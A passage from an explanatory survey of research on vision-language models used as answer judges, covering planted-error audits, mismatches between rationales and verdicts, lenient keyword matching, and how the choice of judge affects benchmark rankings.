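| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
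| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The averages give the 16 MathVista items as much weight as the 104 from HallusionBench, so the ChartQA figures are more reliable for judging charts. Even those are uncertain by about 10 points either way for most judges. Results also vary greatly by task. GPT-4o's Verdict Grounding Score was 0.27 on ChartQA but 0.95 on the maps.

Khanbayov and Kurban didn't count how often the judges disagreed, but the table implies that some of them disagreed often. Gemini-3.5-Flash changed its verdict on 61% of the edited ChartQA charts and Llama-3.2-Vision on 3%. Whenever only one of the two changed its verdict, they must have given opposite verdicts on the same trace, with either the original or the edited chart. That happened on at least 58% of items.

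Judges can also disagree because they notice different kinds of error. On ChartQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 82% of the logical errors and 21% of the visual ones, while Llama-3.2-Vision detected 27% of the logical errors and 51% of the visual ones. Given an answer with one error of each kind, Claude would be more likely to object to the reasoning and Llama to the chart value.

The two tests don't rank the judges in the same order. The Spearman correlation between the two averages is 0.82, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B is third by Verdict Grounding Score and seventh by detection rate. On ChartQA alone, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.68, and Gemini-2.5-Flash drops from fourth to eighth. A developer could therefore choose a different judge depending on which measure they use.

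Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that eight of the nine judges are a generation behind the strongest models. The exception, Gemini-3.5-Flash, has the highest average on both measures. The gap between generations can be large. When Wu and colleagues asked judges to pick the less flawed of two charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in both orders on 4.9% of pairs, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-32B was right in both orders on 68.9%.

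But a newer judge doesn't always do better. Khanbayov and Kurban later tested Qwen3-VL-8B, after predicting in writing that its Verdict Grounding Score would not exceed its detection rate on any of the four sets. The prediction held. On ChartQA, the model's Verdict Grounding Score was only 0.04 and its detection rate only 0.21.

### Six false alarms

Suppose a developer rejects any judge with a Verdict Grounding Score below 0.20, on the grounds that it doesn't use the image. Khanbayov and Kurban count this as a certified false alarm if the judge's detection rate is above 0.5. They found six among the 36 combinations of judge and test set:

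| | Test set | Verdict Grounding Score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ChartQA | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B | HallusionBench | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B | MathVista | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA | 0.00 | 1.00 |

"Certified" is too strong for most of the six cases, because only Claude on HallusionBench and Llama on ScienceQA have detection rates clearly above one half by the usual 95% interval. On ChartQA, the only chart item set of useful size, Llama-3.2-Vision's rate is 51 out of 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50. The judges in the other four cases may still have used the images, because frequent ties would limit a judge that ignores the images to a rate below 0.5. Given only the text of the ChartQA items, the five open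 judges had detection rates from 0 to 0.51.

Claude's ChartQA result is not among the false alarms, although its Verdict Grounding Score was only 0.04. Its detection rate of 0.21 is too low to prove that it used the charts, but it doesn't prove that Claude ignored them, because a judge that gives most pairs of traces the same score will have a low detection rate either way.

### Why verdicts stay the same after an edit

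Models can miss obvious changes to familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models answered whether animals in images had four legs. They were right about every original image but only 25% of the edited ones, such as one of a puma with five legs. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 original images and gave the same number for 131 of them after an edit had changed the correct count.

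One explanation for a missed edit is that the model never perceives the change. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) supports another explanation, that the model registers the visual detail but gives more weight to its expectations from language. The formula for missed edits can't distinguish the two explanations, because it depends only on the value the judge uses for its verdict.

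Neither explanation fits ordinary charts very well. People and models expect a puma to have four legs, but few have expectations about the height of a particular bar. *Chartographer* asked models questions about ChartQA charts and then about versions with different data. When they answered the original correctly, commercial models were also right on 93% of the changed charts and open models on 85%. Commercial models wrongly repeated their old answer 0.5% of the time, and open models 2.3%.

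Five of the nine audited judges were among these models. InternVL3-8B answered 82% of the questions about changed ChartQA charts correctly, but as a judge it changed its verdict on only 29% of edited charts. The two studies did not use the same charts and questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many verdicts stayed the same for reasons other than a failure to read the new bar.

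The threshold may be one such reason. On ScienceQA, Llama-3.2-Vision's average score moved from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between accepting and rejecting. The model therefore did respond to the image, even though its Verdict Grounding Score was 0.00. This was the clearest of the six false alarms, and the formula would attribute it entirely to missed edits.

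Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether larger edits affect more verdicts, as they should if judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see. On 511 edited ChartQA charts, larger edits did not affect more verdicts for three of the four open judges. The fourth, Llama-3.2-Vision, showed a statistically significant rise, but its results for the different edit sizes were all within 3 percentage points of each other.

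### Choosing among several traces

A judge often has to pick the best of several answers, such as the one to show a user. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on ChartQA with the eight judges other than Gemini-3.5-Flash. The six candidates were the correct trace, the corrupted trace, one with a logical error, and three with other false bar values, such as half the true value. The trace a judge scored highest counted as its choice.

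Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a visually wrong trace least often of the judges, at a rate of 0.11, and Llama-3.2-Vision did so most often, at 0.71. An appendix table gives lower rates for these two, 0.08 and 0.55. The difference may come from the number of candidates, since the researchers began with three and added the rest later.

Neither test predicted these rates. The Verdict Grounding Score had a correlation of 0.00 with the rate of wrong choices on ChartQA. The detection rate had a correlation of +0.60, which would mean that judges better at detecting errors chose wrong traces more often, but on ScienceQA the correlation was −0.66. With eight judges, neither +0.60 nor −0.66 is statistically significant.

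Claude scored the correct trace above the corrupted one on only 21% of items, yet it chose a wrong trace on just 11%. The correct trace must therefore have come first without a clear lead on at least 68% of items. Claude probably gave many traces equal scores, and the tie-breaking rule favoured the correct one. Khanbayov and Kurban similarly suggest that Claude was abstaining rather than telling the traces apart. If so, breaking ties at random would have made its error rate much higher.

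### Removing the image and adding an irrelevant one

The image reliance score of Zou and colleagues compares accuracy with and without the image. Khanbayov and Kurban object that this requires known correct verdicts and, as the previous section mentioned, mixes the effect of removing the image with the effect of what it shows. To separate these effects, they replaced each image with a blank one and then with an image from another item. The figures are averages over the four sets:

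| Verdicts that changed (%) | Blank image | Image from another item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 33 |
| Average of the four commercial judges | 77 | 57 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 73 | 60 |
| Average of the other four open judges | 24 | 41 |

Neither a blank picture nor a chart of rainfall supports a trace about bicycle sales, so a judge that compares the trace with the image should treat the two alike. Claude reacted almost three times as often to a blank picture as to a wrong chart. A test that only removes the image would make Claude look highly dependent on visual content, although it rarely reacted when the content was wrong. The four open judges reacted more often to a wrong chart than to a blank picture, so the same test would understate their use of the image.

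Testing with blank images still gives an upper limit on how much seeing the chart can improve a judge's accuracy. Llama-3.2-Vision changed only 7% of its verdicts on ChartQA when the chart was blanked, so seeing the chart can't raise its accuracy there by more than 7 percentage points.

An image can also change verdicts when it shouldn't matter. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had thirteen judges label whether a phrase in a sentence was literal or figurative. For example, "kicked the bucket" can describe a death or a spill. The judges were told to ignore the accompanying picture. Adding a picture of the meaning used in the sentence changed 20.5% of labels, and adding a picture of the other meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the picture but removing the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%.

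When a judge's label changed between the two pictures, it moved towards the meaning shown in the picture only 37% of the time. Overall agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all conditions, so the average didn't reveal this instability. The task was to label idioms, so these rates may not carry over to charts. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) found a related problem with judges of AI-generated pictures. Adding a clearly worse candidate often changed which picture won.

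### How the planted errors could mislead

The audit's errors are synthetic. Each corrupted trace has one false value in otherwise fluent text, while real answers can contain several errors, vague statements and unusual wording. A judge's detection rate on planted errors may therefore differ from its rate on the errors that models make themselves.

It is also hard to plant an error that judges can't detect from the text alone. In the first version of the ScienceQA items, judges without the image still detected the error nearly every time, because the text named the highlighted state and they could check its capital from memory. When the researchers removed the name, detection stayed high because the false capital was usually not among the answer choices. Fixing this reduced the set from 48 items to 22. The researchers also dropped a set of ordinary photographs after people found that only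 70% of the edits worked. On ChartQA, people checked 50 edits and found all valid.

Editing an image can leave marks that affect a judge, whatever the content of the edit. To estimate this effect, the researchers applied the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of each image. Using these images in place of the re-encoded ones changed the Verdict Grounding Score by an average of only 0.025 for the eight older judges. On ChartQA, however, Gemini-2.5-Flash's score fell from 0.38 to 0.27, so editing marks may explain part of its apparent response to the new bar.

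### Training judges on planted visual errors

Park and colleagues used planted errors to train judges as well as to test them. Their test, covered in the previous section, leaves the image unedited, as does the test behind the detection rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct answer 69.5% of the time, close to its detection rate of 0.63 in the audit. The judges were right more than 80% of the time when the wrong answer also contained faulty reasoning, which they could object to without the image.

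To train the judge, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers. In each set, one answer is correct, one has a false visual detail, and one has both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning. The judge earns the full reward for ranking them in that order, two thirds of it for swapping two adjacent answers, and nothing for reversing the order. This teaches it to penalise a visual error even when the reasoning is sound.

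After this training, Flex-Judge-VL-7B's error rate on new pairs with a false visual detail fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors on questions the judge could answer when asked directly fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of pairs, and errors on questions it couldn't answer fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of visual details the judge could already identify.

The benefit for charts is less clear. These are the results on the chart items in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, before and after training:

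| | Flex-Judge-VL-7B, before | After | Qwen3-VL-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (correlation with people) | 0.513 | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.609 |
| Pairs, ties left out (agreement) | 56.4% | 54.6% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| Batch ranking (distance, lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.452 | 0.426 |

Flex-Judge improved at scoring chart answers but got worse at comparing and ranking them. Qwen3-VL-4B improved at all three, though only slightly at scoring and comparing. Chart questions made up only 7% of the training data, and all came from a set about maps. The absolute scores are not comparable with earlier results from this benchmark, because Park and colleagues list GPT-4V at 49.5% on chart pairs without ties, while Chen and colleagues reported 84.9%.

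Much of the general improvement may come from training on preferences of any kind. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on the same number of ordinary pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. This raised its agreement with people on pairs without ties from 62.3% to 64.1% over the whole benchmark. Training on pairs with planted visual errors raised it to 64.4%, and training on rankings of all three answers raised it to 64.8%.

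## What judges write in their reasons, and whether their verdicts match

A judge that gives a wrong answer full marks may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and treated it as minor. Its written rationale may show which. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and BITS Pilani planted errors in good answers and had four judge models grade them. They checked whether one judge's rationales mentioned errors that its scores didn't reflect.

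### Planted errors and three ways of grading

The study's benchmark has more than 4,000 altered outputs and 40 kinds of alteration. Over half are generated images, and the other 1,726 are answers to questions about images. Of these answers, 1,253 contain one of 18 kinds of planted error, and 473 contain a change that annotators considered harmless.

Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the original answers and altered them, and people checked the alterations. One question is about a billboard showing a city's commuting targets. The original answer uses the billboard's target of a 25% rise in active commuting, which leaves 75,000 people still using cars or public transport. The altered answer uses 20% instead, which gives 76,000. The altered answer is internally consistent, so a judge has to read the billboard to find the error.

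These are the shares of planted errors that each judge missed:

| Errors missed (%) | Single score, plain prompt | Single score, by criterion | Pair, plain prompt | Pair, by criterion | Score with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.3 | 27.8 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 24.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 21.8 |

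The definition of a miss depends on the method:

- With single scores, a judge misses an error if it gives the altered answer the same score as the original.
- In a pairwise comparison, it misses an error if it doesn't pick the original as the only winner.
- With a reference answer, it misses an error if it gives the altered answer a perfect score.

The "by criterion" prompts ask the judge for separate grades on qualities such as trustworthiness and completeness. The judge is counted as missing an error only if every relevant grade stays the same.

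The researchers conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable method and single scoring the least. When giving single scores, judges missed the most errors if the alteration changed a visible detail, such as an object or a colour, or the meaning or cultural context of a scene. One altered answer, for example, changed strawberries on a table to raspberries. Judges missed substantially fewer of these errors when they were shown both versions. More reasoning before the verdict improved single scores but generally made pairwise verdicts worse.

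Gemini-3.1-Pro missed the fewest errors when judging answers in pairs, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote both the original answers and the errors. The reference answers also made the task easier, because the altered answer differed from the reference only at the inserted error. When the researchers reworded the reference, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%, so the judges had found some of the errors by comparing the two texts.

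### Judges react to harmless changes almost as often

A judge that detects errors should still keep the same verdict when a change is harmless, such as a rewording of the original answer. This table compares how often the judges reacted to errors and to harmless changes under the plain prompts. Each figure is 100% minus the published rate.

| Judge reacted (%) | Single score, errors | Single score, harmless | Pair, errors | Pair, harmless | Reference, errors | Reference, harmless |
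|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.7 | 56.6 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 56.9 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4 | 50.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 78.2 | 73.9 |

Claude changed its single score after 58.4% of real errors and 56.9% of harmless changes, a difference well within the margin of error. Only Gemini and Qwen changed their single scores clearly more often after errors than after harmless changes. A low miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge found the errors. The published rates also count score increases and decreases alike, so a judge that raised its score for a wrong answer would count as having caught the error.

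Prompts that ask for a separate grade on each criterion have the same problem. They cut Claude's misses from 41.6% to 24.6% but raised its reactions to harmless changes from 56.9% to 73.7%. A judge that gives several grades instead of one has more chances to change at least one of them.

In pairwise comparisons, the judges picked a winner on more than three quarters of the harmless pairs with every prompt. The researchers suggest that judges do this when forced to choose, but the prompts allowed them to call both answers equally good. If the researchers counted these verdicts as they did for real errors, the winner was always the original. That would mean Claude picked the original more often when the other answer was equally good than when it contained an error.

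The judges may have preferred the originals for reasons other than the planted errors, such as smoother wording. Some "harmless" changes may also have made the answers slightly worse. Either way, the high success rate in pairs probably overstates how often the judges identified the error.

Preferences about wording affect how often judges agree. Two judges that both favor smoother text will agree on many pairs even if neither has checked the image, while judges that favor different wording will disagree on pairs that both should have called a tie.

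### When the rationale mentions an error but the score stays the same

To compare reasons with scores, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Flash check whether each of Gemini-3.1-Pro's rationales identified any error. When one did, they counted the error as caught, whatever the score. This lowered the miss rate slightly, more for single scores than for pairs.

The paper concludes that evaluators "often recognize errors in their justifications without reflecting them in scores". This is stronger than its own analysis supports, which describes the improvement from reading the rationales as marginal. If the rationales reveal only a few of the missed errors, most of those errors must have been absent from the rationales too. Gemini's main problem was therefore failing to report errors, rather than reporting them without changing the score. The check covered only Gemini, so the gap between rationales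 and scores may be larger or smaller for GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen.

Even the small improvement may be overstated, because a rationale counted if it mentioned any error, not just the planted one. For example, a rationale with a correct description of the strawberries but a complaint about the number of apples would have counted.

The gap would be larger for single scores because a small error need not change them. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge can mention a small slip and still give the answer a 4, the same score it gave the original. In a pairwise comparison of two nearly identical answers, the same slip is enough to decide the winner. If a judge mentions an error but leaves the score unchanged, this may therefore reflect a coarse scale rather than a contradiction.

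Ignoring the change may also be reasonable. About 14% of the planted errors make an answer vaguer or less complete but not false. In one example, a cat behind a "stack of thick hardcover books" becomes an animal behind a "stack of items". A judge that scores mainly on correctness could mention the vagueness without changing the score.

### Four sources of disagreement

The electric bicycle example from the first section can show what rationales add. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is more detailed but wrongly claims that sales kept growing in 2023. Suppose one judge picks A and another picks B. These invented rationales for B all lead to the same verdict for different reasons:

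| Source of disagreement | Rationale for picking B | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Different reading of the image | "Both answers match the chart, and B is more detailed." | Ask the judge whether the 2022 or the 2023 bar is taller |
| Same reading, different weight | "B is wrong about 2023 but explains 2020 to 2022 better." | Ask for a verdict on correctness alone |
| Outside knowledge as support | "Electric bicycle sales grow every year, so B's claim about 2023 is right." | Remove the chart and see whether the judge still accepts the claim |
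| Verdict contradicts the reasons | "B makes a false claim, so A is better. Winner: B." | Compare the verdict with the reasons, and run the judge again |

Published rationales contain real examples of each, but every example below shows only one judge, whose verdict conflicts with a person's, a known correct answer or another of its own verdicts.

In the example about Polish hospital beds, LLaVA-Critic-7B's description of the chart matched whichever caption came first. A false description in a rationale therefore doesn't prove that the model can't read the image, since it may have copied the description from an answer. Asking about the chart without showing the answers would help to distinguish misreading from copying.

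Judges may also give criteria different weight. The same judge chose the detailed Super Bowl caption over the concise one, which it could do without misreading anything. Zou and colleagues point out that common instructions encourage such choices. They argue that accuracy is the only one of the five criteria that requires the image; the others are helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. If a judge weighs all five equally, a more detailed answer could win on most of them despite a factual error.

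Judges can also agree on what an image contains but disagree about what to conclude from it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked models whether an image would persuade people to follow a piece of advice. For the advice "Make coffee at home", a model found a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, but three of the four human annotators found it unpersuasive. The researchers found that many of the models' rationales took the same shortcut, treating the presence of a related object as enough to make an image persuasive.

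Judges can disagree about whether an answer may rely on outside knowledge. In the aircraft example from Zou and colleagues, the photograph doesn't show enough to confirm that the aircraft is a Boeing 747. A judge that accepts this detail because it is plausible will disagree with one that requires visible evidence, even if both see the same aircraft.

Judges can also reach a correct verdict through outside knowledge. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, judges identified false state capitals without seeing the map. Such verdicts aren't evidence of visual grounding.

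**Contradictions.** In the example about internet users, LLaVA-Critic-7B picked a winner and then explained why that answer was wrong. In the park bench example, the verdict contradicted the judge's own answer to a separate request. A developer can find the first kind of contradiction by reading the rationale alone, but finding the second takes another request because the rationale may support the wrong verdict.

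The four sources can occur together. A judge may misread a bar partly because a detailed answer describes it wrongly, and then give that answer extra credit for its detail.

### Keyword matching and leniency

Some judges accept an answer because it contains the right words. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) found examples of this in a benchmark of 653 questions about images from Korean online communities. Many are vague questions such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photograph of a metal fitting left in a ceiling.

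GPT-5-mini graded the answers against a checklist of one to five requirements per question. It gave 1 point for each requirement the answer met, half a point for each one partly met, and 0 for the rest. Before awarding any points, it had to quote evidence from the answer and explain its decision. Its instructions included the question, the answer and the checklist, but no image, so the checklist had to contain all the visual information needed for grading.

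The checklist matters because vague questions are hard for models to interpret. When Choi and colleagues rewrote the questions to include the missing context, the scores of the six models they tested rose by 8 to 22 points, with GPT-5 rising from 48.0% to 57.6%. A judge without a checklist would face the same vague question as the answering model. One judge might think "this" meant the hook the user had already removed, while another might think it meant the metal fitting. They would then prefer different answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy or detail.

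GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed closely when they graded the same 250 answers with the checklist. The correlation between any two judges' scores was between 0.86 and 0.90. Choi and colleagues had picked equal numbers of answers from five score ranges, which tends to produce higher correlations than a sample in which most scores are close together.

Four people then rated how appropriate GPT-5-mini's gradings were. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 as evidence of agreement with people, but it is hard to interpret because the four people rated the judge's work instead of scoring the answers independently. The written comments are more informative. According to them, GPT-5-mini gave points for matching words without checking whether the answer met the requirement, was too generous to incomplete explanations, and graded some cases that were open to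 interpretation. Choi and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred.

One of their checklists shows how keyword matching could go wrong. A user asks about a worm-like creature seen in the sea off Jeju Island. The creature is actually a kind of snail, and the checklist requires the answer to name the species and make clear that it is a snail, not a worm. A judge that only looked for the word "snail" would give a point to an answer that called the creature "a worm often found near snails," even though that answer is wrong.

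The evidence rule in the prompt doesn't prevent this mistake, because the judge can quote the phrase exactly and still misinterpret it. But the quotation makes the mistake easy for a person to find, which a score alone would not.

Keyword matching can also make judges agree when they shouldn't. If all four judges gave points for the same words, their scores would correlate strongly and all be too high. The comments on low-rated gradings cover only GPT-5-mini, so they don't show whether the other three judges also matched keywords.

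### Right verdicts with weak reasons

A judge can pick the right answer without being able to explain why it is better. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens when judges compare text answers. The test had no images, so it covers only the part of judging that doesn't depend on reading a picture.

In each pair, one answer was correct and the other contained a planted error. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the rationales for correct verdicts and decided whether each one identified the relevant error or reason for preferring the better answer, or merely repeated the verdict. The results below come from 245 hard pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong.

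| | Correct verdicts with a supporting reason (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 75–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7 | 57–100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 50–100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0 | 25–100 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 33–100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.2 | 23–77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 11–78 |

These percentages and intervals are consistent with samples of only 4 to 13 rationales per judge, so the table is too uncertain to rank the judges. Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory. Still, the table suggests that correct verdicts with poor reasons are not rare on hard pairs.

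The model that graded the rationales was fairly reliable. It agreed with a person on 91.7% of 120 rationales, and in every disagreement it rejected a rationale that the person accepted. However, the person could see the model's labels, which may have raised agreement.

The measure leaves out wrong verdicts, so a judge that is rarely right can still do well on it. GPT-4o-mini gave a supporting reason for 75.0% of its correct verdicts, but few of its verdicts on the hard pairs were correct. Li and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a judge gives both a correct verdict and a supporting reason. Their estimate is 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

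In the same study, judges noticed different kinds of error even when there was no image to misread. On a separate set of hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right answer in 80.8% of the pairs with a fabricated fact but only 36.7% of those in which the worse answer left out something important. GPT-4o-mini scored 26.9% and 51.7% respectively. The two judges must therefore have disagreed on at least 54% of the pairs with a fabricated fact. Differences in knowledge could explain much of this, since a judge has to know the fact to recognise the fabrication. The set had only 39 pairs with fabrications and 30 with omissions.

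### Whether the reasons caused the verdict

Even a rationale that is accurate and supports the verdict may not describe how the judge reached that verdict. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, the judges were told to write their explanation before their verdict, so the explanation could have influenced the verdict. But they also reasoned privately before replying, and may have settled on a score before writing the explanation that the researchers could read.

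In their study of persuasive images, Lee and colleagues use three tests to examine the link between reasons and verdicts:

1. Is the rationale grounded in the image? GPT-6 Astra checks whether the image supports what the rationale claims.
2. Does the verdict follow from the rationale? GPT-5 reads the rationale and decides whether it supports the verdict.
3. Does the verdict depend on the evidence that the rationale cites? An image editor weakens that evidence, and the researchers measure whether the model becomes less confident in its original verdict.

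Only the third test changes the evidence and measures the effect. For example, the editor might remove the coffee machine from the kitchen picture. If the model's confidence that the picture is persuasive stays the same, the machine probably wasn't the reason for its verdict, even if the rationale cites it.

The tests covered four small models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters each. Without extra training, an average of 61.5% of their rationales were grounded in the image. Lee and colleagues then trained the models on rationales written by larger models, which raised this to 79.3%. The share of verdicts that followed from the rationale also rose by about 9 percentage points. But the verdicts became less sensitive to the cited evidence, most noticeably for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

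The trained models therefore wrote more accurate and consistent reasons, but their verdicts depended less on the evidence in those reasons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' reasons list many visual details, including unimportant ones, and that the small models learned to do the same. A developer who compared only the written reasons would probably trust the trained models more, and would miss the drop in their sensitivity to evidence.

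Judges trained only on verdicts can give verdicts that don't match their reasons. After such training, when Gemma-3-4B was asked to write its rationale first, its verdict matched the rationale only about 81% of the time.

Asking the untrained models for reasons first changed some of their verdicts. Accuracy, averaged over persuasive and unpersuasive images, fell for three of the four models, most of all for Phi-3.5-Vision, from 65.2% to 56.9%. These results don't show which of the stated reasons mattered, or whether the models would have reached the same verdicts with different reasons.

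The third test has weaknesses too. It counts any fall in confidence, however small, and an edit can alter parts of the picture that the rationale didn't mention. People judged that only 74.9% of the edits had weakened the image's support for the model's verdict. Lee and colleagues also used random edits and edits meant to preserve persuasiveness as controls, and concluded that the test measures more than a general reaction to editing.

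They nevertheless caution that none of their measures can show that a model relied on its stated reasons, because different reasoning can lead to the same verdict. In the bicycle example, a judge that picks Answer A may write that Answer B is wrong about 2023. If a new chart makes B's claim true and the judge switches to B, the 2023 bar clearly mattered. But the rationale and the switch don't show whether the judge compared the bars directly or checked B's claim only because A didn't mention 2023.

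## Does changing the judge change the ranking?

Disagreements between judges change a ranking only if those disagreements favour some models over others. In 2026, several research teams tested this by having more than one judge grade the same answers. When the judges had a reference answer, the rankings mostly stayed the same, although the scores changed. Rankings can change much more when the judges have no reference answer.

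### How errors affect a win rate

Suppose model X gives the better answer to 60 of 100 questions and model Y to the other 40. A judge that doesn't allow ties picks the better answer 75% of the time, regardless of which model wrote it. It correctly picks X on 45 of the 60 questions and wrongly picks X on 10 of the other 40. X gets 55 wins instead of 60, so its lead shrinks but it still ranks first.

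If a judge has the same accuracy a on both models' wins, then on average:

measured win rate = 50% + (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

A judge with 75% accuracy halves every lead. A judge with 90% accuracy would give X a win rate of 58%. The two judges produce different win rates, but they will rank the models the same way if there are enough questions.

A developer would need about 190 questions with a perfect judge, and about 780 with the judge that is 75% accurate, to have an 80% chance of detecting X's lead at the usual 5% significance level.

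Suppose another judge is also right on 75 of the 100 questions, but its errors tend to favor Y, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. It wrongly gives Y 20 of X's wins and gives X only 5 of Y's. X now has 60 − 20 + 5 = 45 wins and comes second. X loses its lead if at least 18 of the 25 errors go against it. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong order look more certain.

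Many benchmarks have the judge accept or reject each answer separately, and a model's score is the share of its answers that the judge accepts. A stricter judge then changes the ranking only if it is stricter with some models than with others.

### Four benchmarks with several judges

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models about things that an image or video implies but doesn't directly show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Three judges from different companies graded the same answers from five models.

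*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of web page screenshots and asked what had changed. In most pairs, one visual property of one element differed, such as the thickness of its text. Three judges graded all 57,200 answers.

The other two benchmarks test agents and research systems, which work through a task in several steps. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents create and adapt charts, and five judges graded five agents on 210 tasks. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 systems 102 research questions that require evidence from images, maps or other non-text sources. Twelve judges graded 702 answers from eight of these systems.

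The scores below come from each benchmark's main judge:

| | Did the judge see the image? | What did it grade against? | How far apart were the models? | Same order under every judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | No | Reference answer and rubric | Five models from 27% to 54%, smallest gap 2.3 points | Yes |
| *DiffSpot* | No | Record of the true change | 13 models from 15% to 47%, smallest gap 0.1 points | Yes |
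| *DV-World* | Presumably saw the finished charts | Expert rubrics, with reference charts for some tasks | Five agents from 13 to 44 points, smallest gap 0.3 | Under four of five judges |
| *Mr.LHDR* | Compared text only, as far as described | Reference answer and checklist | 25 systems from 4% to 43%, with several ties | Agreement reported for verdicts, not full rankings |

The judges also agreed closely on individual answers. Any two judges in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* gave the same verdict on 96.2% to 97.5% of answers. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.94 in *DiffSpot*, and between 0.845 and 0.989 for final answers in *Mr.LHDR*.

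Judges can agree this closely much more easily when they only have to compare an answer with a reference, because they can't misread an image they never see. But if the reference or the instructions are wrong, all the judges may make the same error. In *DiffSpot*, for example, an element that becomes more transparent may look lighter or darker depending on its background. The judges can't see the background, so their instructions are to accept either description. This helps them agree, even on an answer that confuses lighter with darker.

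Zhang and colleagues therefore had three human reviewers check 477 of the main judge's verdicts against the screenshots. At least two of the three accepted 97.1% of the verdicts. The paper calls the 1.0% that all three rejected an upper bound on the judge's error rate, but a majority rejected 2.9%, so the true rate may well be higher than 1.0%. The reviewers also read the judge's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more willing to accept its verdicts.

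### A stricter judge is not equally strict with every model

These are the scores that the three judges in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* gave:

| Answers accepted (%) | Claude Opus 5 as judge | GPT-5.6 Terra as judge | Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.7 | 40.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.5 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
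| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9 | 25.2 | 27.1 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's scores averaged 2.4 points below the mean of the other two judges' scores. Guo, Gu and colleagues describe it as uniformly stricter, but the difference ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 points. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 4% to 6% fewer answers from four of the models than Claude Opus 5 did as a judge, and 11% fewer from Claude Fable 5. With GPT-5.6 Terra judging, Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5 therefore fell from 2.3 points to 0.2, or about one answer out of 522. This uneven strictness comes from about ten answers and may be chance, but it nearly reversed the two models' order.

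The researchers also picked the five models from across the leaderboard, which made their order unusually easy to preserve. The leaderboard has 25 models, and 13 of the 24 gaps between neighbours are smaller than one point. Changing the judge altered the gap between the two Claude models by 2.1 points. Similar changes elsewhere would reorder many neighbours, so the result for five models is weak evidence that all 25 would keep their places.

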